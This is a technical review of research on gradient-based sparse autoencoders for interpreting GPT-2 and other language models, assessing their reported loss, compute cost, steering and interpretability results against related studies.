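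Plain TopK might be unfair to the g-SAE, whose encoder and decoder never trained with that rule. A fairer test would discard both encoders and use the same independent method to choose latents from each dictionary. An appendix to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly keeps the trained dictionaries but replaces the encoder with a variant of matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also separates dictionary quality from encoding quality, by comparing each with known true features.

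A better encoder cannot make up for a poor dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), replacing the encoder with a separate optimization for each example did little to improve the recovery of known features, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. g-SAE training therefore addresses the more serious problem only if it improves those directions, and not just the selection of latents.

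The closest test to the missing one is of a different method. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the gradient to choose a layer for each token and trained one TopK SAE on the chosen activations. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, replacing the original activations with this SAE's reconstructions lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE's reconstructions raised it by 0.10.

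This result may depend on the method seeing the next token, so Zeng and colleagues ran two controls. When they chose layers using the model's own most likely next token instead of the true one, the loss still fell by 0.206. When they applied the same layer choices to SAEs trained separately on each layer, the improvement disappeared, so selecting layers at evaluation was not enough and training on the selected activations mattered. ScopeSAE selects layers rather than latents, so these controls don't show whether g-SAEs benefit from seeing the next token, but similar controls would be easy to run.

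ScopeSAE also shows a weakness of added loss as a measure: it falls whenever the correct token becomes more likely, even if the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. ScopeSAE's reconstructions predicted the text better than the original model did, but their KL divergence from the original predictions was about 4.5 times that of the TopK SAE. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as sharper prediction, not damage. But someone who wants to understand what a model does, including its mistakes, needs a reconstruction that preserves its predictions. KL divergence would therefore be a more convincing measure for a method that uses the correct token during encoding.

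Good scores on standard metrics do not show that an SAE has learned good directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions remained competitive on these metrics.

### The cost of gradients

Olmo and colleagues found that training a g-SAE on GPT-2 small took little more time than training a TopK SAE. One of their machines, with eight A100 GPUs, took two to three hours to train each SAE on 14 million tokens. This is under 2,000 tokens per second, far fewer than such a machine can process with a model this small. The language model was probably not the bottleneck, so a backward pass through it would have added little to the total time.

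A larger language model takes up more of the total computation. A TopK SAE at a middle layer requires running the model only up to that layer, while a g-SAE requires running it to the output and then backward to the SAE's layer.

End-to-end training gives some idea of how the compute for g-SAE training grows with model size, though it needs more compute because it also runs the reconstruction through the later layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) reported that ordinary SAE training on GPT-2 Large took 2.1 hours and end-to-end training took 8.4 hours, four times as long. On Gemma-2-2B, the times were 8.2 and 50.0 hours, a ratio of about six. They compared eight methods but did not include the g-SAE.

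Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a more practical objection and named the g-SAE among the methods it applies to. Researchers usually train SAEs on cached activations, without access to gradients. They run the language model once, store its activations and then train many SAEs on the stored data. This remains common. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), for example, uses activations cached offline from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

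The objection is strong for existing caches, but it can be avoided with new ones. Because the gradients a g-SAE uses do not depend on its weights, one could store each gradient with its activation, shuffle the pairs and reuse them for any number of g-SAEs. The main drawbacks would be the extra computation to collect the gradients and twice the storage. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 numbers per activation, a cache of 500 million tokens at two bytes per number would grow from about 2.3 to 4.6 terabytes.

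End-to-end SAEs cannot use such a cache, because their gradients depend on the current reconstruction. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimated how much more language-model computation this could require for six SAEs at a middle layer. The additional passes multiply the computation by four, running the model to the output instead of stopping halfway doubles it, and the lack of a shared cache multiplies it by six, for a total factor of up to 48. By the same count, six g-SAEs would need at most about six times the computation of an ordinary cache, because they need one fewer forward pass and can share cached results.

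### Cheaper ways to lower the loss

Both of these 2025 papers also describe ways to reduce the loss that don't require gradients throughout SAE training. Chen and colleagues leave the SAE unchanged and adapt the language model to it. They insert a trained SAE into the model and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. They train only these matrices, to bring the model's predictions with the SAE inserted closer to its original predictions.

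On Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, this training used 15 million tokens and closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in prediction loss between the model with and without the SAE. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary TopK SAE followed by LoRA reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA was also faster at first, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss.

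The disadvantage is that the researcher then studies a modified model. Chen and colleagues also closed up to half of the gap without changing any latents, so a lower added loss, including the g-SAE's, can come from something other than a better dictionary.

Karvonen instead changes the SAE, but only at the end of training. Most of the training uses ordinary reconstruction error. For the last 25 million tokens, the loss becomes

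$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right)$$

where KL measures the difference between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The program resets $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms have equal weight. This fine-tuning reduced the loss gap by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, with a total budget of 500 million tokens, it matched or outperformed full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time. It did worse at the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents.

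Karvonen found that fine-tuning, LoRA and small adapters placed after the SAE each helped alone, but combining them brought little further improvement. An adapter of only rank 2 on the SAE's own weights gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. He concluded that SAEs trained on reconstruction error probably share a simple source of error that several methods can correct.

If g-SAEs correct the same error as a short fine-tune, their advantage over TopK SAEs in added loss might disappear once both are fine-tuned. This is untested, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Karvonen compared their methods with g-SAEs. The fine-tune's 25 million tokens are more than Olmo and colleagues used to train their SAEs, but only a few percent of the tokens typically used for larger models.

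### What a lower loss is worth

Karvonen's results on SAEBench show why a lower loss may not be enough. Fine-tuned TopK SAEs improved on two tests of whether a few latents isolate a concept. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it predicts a profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one category leaves the others intact. The same SAEs got worse on RAVEL and on removing unwanted knowledge from the model. End-to-end SAEs scored lower than ordinary ones on several tests, although their loss was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs.

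Some of these differences are more reliable than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran the tests on a single SAE five times, with a different random seed each time. RAVEL scores varied by at most 0.3 percent, spurious correlation removal by 3 to 6 percent, and targeted probe perturbation by 16 to 39 percent when it deleted only a few latents. A decline on RAVEL is therefore stronger evidence than an equally large gain on either of the other two tests.

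In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) called the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs. They evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types, none of them g-SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. If a lower loss does not guarantee better latents, the g-SAE's slightly lower added loss is weak evidence on its own. Tests of the latents themselves would give more direct evidence, such as the steering experiments and human ratings that Olmo and colleagues also ran.

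Karvonen and colleagues also recommend comparing SAEs at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active latents. Only two of the five levels in the dead-latent table, 32 and 64, are in this range.

The small training budget also matters, though more for some results than for others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four types of SAE and three language models. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens achieved much of the performance of those trained on 500 million, especially on reconstruction. Olmo and colleagues' 14 million tokens may therefore have been enough for a reasonable comparison of added loss, although Ghosh and colleagues did not test GPT-2 or g-SAEs.

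Individual latents were much less reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared each latent with those in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a match only if the same latent was closest by both encoder and decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each. For an SAE on Gemma-2-2B that applies the TopK limit across a batch, 2.2 percent of latents matched after 5 million tokens, 16.9 percent after 25 million and 28.9 percent after 50 million. Many of the latents in a g-SAE trained on 14 million tokens would therefore probably change with longer training, though more data would not guarantee a perfect match, since latents also differ between training runs.

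As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the g-SAE results, so the findings on added loss and dead latents rest on one team's experiments with GPT-2.

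## Steering with g-SAE latents and how readable they are

Olmo and colleagues tested the latents' decoder directions as steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to change the model's output. They also asked people to judge how interpretable the latents were.

### The steering test

The test checks whether a latent raises the probability of the tokens its direction points to. For latent $i$ it works as follows:

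1. Multiply the decoder direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Put the $n$ tokens with the highest scores in a set $L$. These are the latent's associated tokens.
3. Scale $d_i$ to length one, multiply it by a strength $\alpha$, add it to the activation $x$ and run the rest of the model.
4. Add up the changes in the probabilities of the associated tokens:

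$$\sum_{j\in L}\left(\mathcal{M}\!\left(x+\alpha\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\right)_j-\mathcal{M}(x)_j\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the function from the activation to the model's output probabilities. If steering raises the combined probability of "dog", "dogs" and "puppy" from 0.01 to 0.06, the latent's score is 0.05.

On average, g-SAE latents added over five times as much probability to their associated tokens as TopK latents did. They also had less spill, meaning they added less probability to all other tokens.

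Olmo and colleagues then looked at the distribution of steering effects, using 1,000 latents from each SAE at layer 7, with $\alpha = 50$ and 10 input sequences per latent. The upper tails for the g-SAE and the TopK SAE looked much alike. The g-SAE had a higher mean because fewer of its latents failed to affect their associated tokens. The team took this as a good sign because it suggests that g-SAEs learn a larger number of naturally influential latents rather than latents with unnaturally strong effects.

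If effective latents are about equally strong in both SAEs, a fivefold difference in the mean implies that the g-SAE has about five times as many of them, so at most 20 percent of the TopK latents could be effective. Dead latents cannot explain a gap this large. The team meant to steer only with live latents, and even if some dead ones were included, the g-SAE's share of live latents was only about 16 percent higher.

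### What the steering test rewards

The choice of associated tokens may favor the g-SAE, a possibility that Olmo and colleagues do not discuss. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector added at layer 7 reaches the output directly as well as through the later layers. If we ignore those layers and the final normalization, the gradient of the prediction loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_t p_t\,u_t-u_{\text{next}}$$

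where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$, $u_t$ is that token's column of $W_U$, and $u_{\text{next}}$ is the column for the token that came next. The slope along $d_i$ is then the average of the scores $u_t\cdot d_i$, weighted by probability, minus the score of the next token. It is steep when the latent pushes the next token's score far above or below that average.

The g-SAE's ranking therefore favors latents that write directly to the vocabulary, which are also the most likely to do well in the steering test. Later layers in the real model add other terms to the gradient, so the size of this effect is unclear. But part of the fivefold gain may come from directions that are easier to read through $W_U$, rather than from greater overall influence. A latent that makes a later layer copy a name from earlier in the text could have a large effect and still score close to zero.

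Measuring probabilities also makes differences look large. When a token's probability is small, it grows exponentially with the token's score, so a fivefold difference in probability corresponds to a difference of only about 1.6 in the score.

The definition of spill is also unclear. Probabilities add up to one, so if the associated tokens gain 0.05 in total, all other tokens lose 0.05. A net measure of spill would therefore add no information, and it would be negative whenever steering worked. Olmo and colleagues must have counted something else, but they do not say what.

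They may have added up only the increases among the other tokens, which would be a reasonable measure of unwanted side effects. Or they may have added up the absolute changes. Spill would then include the decreases that make room for the associated tokens, so successful steering would itself increase it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used a very similar measure on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They amplified a latent while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the 20 tokens that the latent's direction points to most. The latent's output score was the probability of whichever of these tokens the model ranked highest, weighted by that token's rank. The score was near zero for most latents in the first half of each model and much higher in the last third. A low score in an early layer may only mean that later layers still have to process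 the latent's direction before it affects particular tokens. Olmo and colleagues compared SAEs at the same layer, so depth should not bias their comparison, but some of the latents that seem ineffective may have indirect effects.

Olmo and colleagues leave open whether better steering of tokens extends to more abstract properties, such as the topic of a text. Arad and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They used AxBench, a benchmark that scores responses on whether they include a given concept, read fluently and follow the instructions. When they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average score for SAE steering on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

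Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with previously published SAE scores. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the gains were 86 and 21 percent. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter. Even so, the results suggest that a latent's effects on single tokens help predict how well it steers toward a concept.

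### Activation frequency and near-duplicate directions

The typical g-SAE latent is more specific than those of the other SAEs. With 32 active latents per token, the median latent in Olmo and colleagues' samples was active on 0.24 percent of tokens for the g-SAE, 0.43 percent for the TopK SAE and 1.10 percent for the e2e SAE. The g-SAE had fewer latents that were active on more than 1 percent of tokens, but more that were active on over 10 percent.

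The e2e figure is hard to reconcile with a dictionary of 15,360 latents, of which about 10,900 would be live according to the dead-latent results. If half of the live latents were each active on at least 1.1 percent of tokens, they would average about 60 active latents per token, nearly twice the limit of 32. Either the sample contained too many common latents or the dictionary was smaller, so the medians are only a rough guide.

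Latents that are active on over 10 percent of tokens can be hard to interpret, since they may respond to many unrelated patterns, but some have a clear function. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies 114 latents at a model's final layer that raise or lower the scores of tokens starting with a particular letter. Of these, 21 were active on more than 10 percent of tokens. A method that favors influence on the next token could plausibly find more such latents. But they were this common only at the final layer, and the g-SAE results come from the middle of GPT-2.

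The g-SAE also had more near-duplicate latents. Olmo and colleagues matched each decoder direction with the most similar other direction in the same SAE, and the average similarity was higher for the g-SAE than for the other types. This can be a sign of feature splitting, in which an SAE learns several latents for what seems to be a single feature.

The slopes that Olmo and colleagues measured at layer 7 show where these near-duplicates lie. The table gives the average for each group of latents (× 10⁻⁵):

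| Similarity to nearest neighbor | TopK | g-SAE | e2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.187 | 2.070 | 2.221 |
| Middle | 2.313 | 2.538 | 2.502 |
| Highest | 2.366 | 2.861 | 3.428 |

The g-SAE's near-duplicates cluster where the loss is steep. Dead latents probably make up much of the first row, so the other two rows give a fairer comparison. Between those two rows, the slope rises by 13 percent for the g-SAE, 2 percent for the TopK SAE and 37 percent for the e2e SAE. With 30 latents per group, the smaller differences could be noise.

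Olmo and colleagues suggest that the g-SAE may assign more latents to influential directions, but they are unsure whether this worsens feature splitting. Steep slopes do not guarantee strong steering. The e2e near-duplicates had the steepest slopes, but the team notes that e2e latents appear less influential than those of standard SAEs.

Near-duplicates could also inflate the steering average. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents close to a probe direction, one that separates examples with a target behavior from those without it, tend to steer about equally well. Ten g-SAE latents close to one effective direction would count as ten effective latents in a random sample, even though they offer little more control than one. Grouping near-duplicates before averaging would show how much of the fivefold gain remains.

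### Human ratings

Olmo and colleagues also checked whether greater influence made the latents harder to interpret. Three raters looked at text samples that activated a latent and judged whether the latent represented a single concept, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The study was double-blind, so the raters did not know which type of SAE a latent came from. They rated g-SAE and TopK latents as similarly interpretable and e2e latents as slightly less so.

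The paper reports 16 SAEs, which is probably a mistake. Three types of SAE at each of four layers (3, 5, 7 and 9) makes 12, and dividing the 384 samples by 32 per SAE also gives 12.

That leaves 128 samples for each type, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If the raters answered "Yes" for about 70 percent of the samples of each type, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points. The g-SAE could therefore still be modestly less interpretable, even though the team concluded that it has "no measurable cost" to interpretability.

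Similar ratings are also weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The ratings also don't measure a latent's effect on the output, because raters saw only where it was active. Arad and colleagues found that few latents had both a high output score and a high input score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its direction points to.

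### Choosing influential latents after training

Researchers can also look for influential latents in an existing SAE with GradSAE, the method from *Beyond Input Activations*. GradSAE multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation, then averages the result over the input tokens.

Dong Shu, Xuansheng Wu and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using an SAE with 131,000 latents at layer 9. The model read short passages and answered questions about them, and the team kept only questions that it answered correctly. They then removed the highest-scoring latents and measured how often the answer still matched exactly:

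| Latents removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

When GradSAE and selection by activation each picked the top half of the active latents, only 18 percent of their choices overlapped. GradSAE's advantage was larger in later layers. At layer 31, removing the half picked by GradSAE left 6.5 percent of answers correct, compared with 69.5 percent for the half picked by activation.

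Steering was much less successful than finding the latents that an answer depends on. The team replaced the top latents for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the second answer, peaked at 10.2 percent with 10 latents, compared with 6.7 percent for selection by activation.

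Guo and colleagues also found that gradients help choose latents for steering. When they shifted activations by each latent's maximum activation, the gradient identified the latent with the largest effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the standard discovery method's ranking did so in 3.

These results weaken the case for training a new g-SAE. The similar upper tails in the steering test suggest that an ordinary TopK SAE already contains latents about as effective as the best g-SAE latents, and a researcher could find them by testing every latent. Computing the output score takes one forward pass per latent on a prompt of about five tokens, or roughly 77,000 tokens for a dictionary of 15,360 latents. Training a new g-SAE takes 14 million tokens.

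Filtering cannot add latents to a dictionary, so retraining could still be worthwhile if g-SAEs contain effective latents for concepts that TopK SAEs miss. Testing this would require filtering both dictionaries with the same score and counting the distinct concepts each can steer. Olmo and colleagues report only averages and distributions over latents, which do not show how many concepts the latents cover.

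### The same latent in different contexts

GradSAE scores a latent's influence on one particular answer, which can differ considerably from its influence across the many contexts where a steering vector has to work. For different questions about the same passage, the top half of latents ranked by GradSAE overlapped by only 50 percent, compared with 90 percent when latents were ranked by activation.

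*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this variation directly. The researchers used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, including a TopK SAE but no g-SAE. They removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all tokens changed, and tested whether these changes pointed in a consistent direction.

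A single consistent direction was rare even among latents involved in a factual task, naming the country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, 25 had one. The share was higher among TopK latents but still small, at 14 of 1,167. Another 36 percent of the TopK latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

Latents involved in copying, rule-following and similar tasks were even less consistent, and only 3 of 239 had a single direction. Hoang and colleagues note that copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising the scores of different tokens. Yet removing nine of these TopK latents lowered accuracy from 100 to 18 percent on a task that required matching words to labels given in the prompt, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94 percent on average. Such latents would probably do badly in the g-SAE steering test,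 because no fixed set of tokens captures what they do.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Hoang and colleagues measured changes across the whole vocabulary, so a latent could reliably raise its associated tokens and still fail their test because the other changes varied. They also removed latents, whereas Olmo and colleagues added a strong push that could have a more uniform effect. Still, an average over 10 sequences can hide a latent that works very well on two and not at all on the other eight. Reporting the spread across sequences for each latent would show how often this happens with g-SAEs.
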